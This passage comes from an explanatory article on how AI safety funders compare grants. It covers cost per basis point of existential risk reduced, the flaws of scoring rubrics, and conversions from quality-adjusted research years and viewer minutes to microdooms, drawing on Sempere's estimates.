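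The staff member said that some groups want to depend less on one funder, some are waiting for a review, and some fall below the funding bar, and that Coefficient Giving sometimes has private information that makes a group look worse. If both funders used a common unit and published a price per basis point for METR, readers could see whether the funders disagreed about what METR achieves or about how much to pay for it. The figures would not explain a disagreement that rests on private information.

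These funders have little time to estimate such prices. Coefficient Giving expects a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, or about $15,000 per working hour. Buhl's rough estimate for resilient foods took 15 to 20 hours, during which a grantmaker could direct around $300,000 to other projects. Spending that long may be worthwhile before a $10 million grant, but hardly before a $100,000 one. According to Sempere, the Long-Term Future Fund tends to spend only about an hour on each grant.

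Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, publishes a list of factors instead. It considers what would happen without the grant, whether the project might cause harm, how strong the organization is, and whether an opportunity will soon disappear. It explains five AI grants from the first half of 2026 by describing the gaps they fill, such as regulators' lack of means to test advanced models. A reader can judge whether each explanation is sensible, but can't tell from it how a grant for testing AI models compares with one for talks about nuclear weapons.

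### Judgment, rubrics and other substitutes

Sempere reviews ten ways of judging projects. Three would come closest to measuring a project's effects, but they are impossible or unlikely to work. Randomized trials would require many copies of the world. Shapley values, which divide credit by averaging what each contributor adds in every possible combination, would require even more copies. Natural experiments are slightly more realistic. An evaluator could compare people who barely got into a research fellowship with those who just missed out, but few programs have enough participants.

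Of the other seven, Sempere recommends estimating intermediate outputs and using sanity checks or thresholds. He gives a "maybe" to direct estimates of risk reduction and comparisons between pairs of projects, because both take considerable effort and the results may not convince anyone else. He accepts expert intuition in moderation, since evaluators have no practical way to avoid it, but doesn't really recommend copying other funders. If two funders like the same project, each may wait for the other to pay for it, or take the other's hesitation as a sign that something is wrong.

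Scoring rubrics cannot support comparisons between safety interventions. An evaluator using a rubric scores a project on several qualities and adds up the points. Suppose the qualities are the size of the problem, the strength of the team, the lack of other funding and the chance of success, each scored from 0 to 5. A project with no chance of success but full marks elsewhere gets 15 points, while a decent project with 3 for everything gets 12. The first project scores higher, but its expected benefit is zero because a benefit has to be multiplied by its probability.

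A rubric can avoid this mistake if each extra point stands for the same multiple, such as ten times as much value. Adding points then has the same effect as multiplying the underlying quantities. But evaluators have to estimate those quantities to assign the points, so the rubric saves them little work.

### From research years to basis points

An intermediate unit counts something a project produces on the way to reducing risk. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, has compared training programs and competitions in "quality-adjusted research years", which give more weight to better and more relevant research. In 2025, evaluators of AI safety videos used "quality-adjusted viewer minutes", which adjust viewing time for the audience and the message. These units are easier to estimate than basis points because evaluators can count researchers or minutes, although the quality weights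 are still judgments.

Each unit works well for comparing similar projects. If one fellowship produces 20 quality-adjusted research years for $1 million and another produces 10 for the same amount, the first is better however much a research year reduces risk. Comparing a fellowship with the resilient food pilots requires converting between their units.

Sempere's inputs for the AI safety community are about 1,700 people who have worked for an average of 4.6 years, or around 7,900 research years. If this work has removed 30 basis points of risk, the average year has averted 0.38 microdooms, and 20 average years would avert about 8. With logarithmic returns, new work in a field of this size averts about a seventh as much per year, so the fellowship's 20 years would avert about 1 microdoom, at a cost of $100 million per basis point.

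That is cheaper than Buhl's $260 million for the food pilots, but the comparison depends on how much the field has achieved, for which Sempere's range is 1 to 200 basis points.

| Risk the field has removed so far | Effect of 20 more research years | Price per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 basis point | 0.03 microdooms | $3 billion |
| 30 basis points | 1 microdoom | $100 million |
| 200 basis points | 7 microdooms | $15 million |

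In the last row, the fellowship is about 17 times as cost-effective as the food pilots, while in the first it is less than a tenth as cost-effective. Counting research years carefully does not narrow that gap. The conversion also assumes that a quality-adjusted year equals an average year in the field. If the Center for AI Safety's standard researcher were twice as productive as the field's average researcher, the fellowship would avert twice as much risk.

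To compare videos with the fellowship, an evaluator also has to estimate how many viewer minutes lead to one extra research year. Suppose $1 million pays for videos that people watch for 10 million quality-adjusted minutes. If the videos reduce risk only by drawing people into research, they match the fellowship when every 500,000 minutes lead to one extra research year. If they also change how people vote, the evaluator needs a second estimate of how those votes affect existential risk, because research years don't measure that effect.

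### Sempere's doubts

By the time the work on thresholds appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, Sempere had "lost the youthful innocence to think it'd be worth the effort", given the peculiarities of funding institutions. Sempere doubts that funders would use such estimates, but still thinks an evaluator can learn something from making them.

The doubt gets some support from Coefficient Giving, which says its AI grants are limited mainly by a shortage of people who can investigate projects, develop strategy and recruit founders for organizations that don't yet exist. A more accurate estimate of the price per basis point would help those people choose between proposals, but it would do little to produce them.
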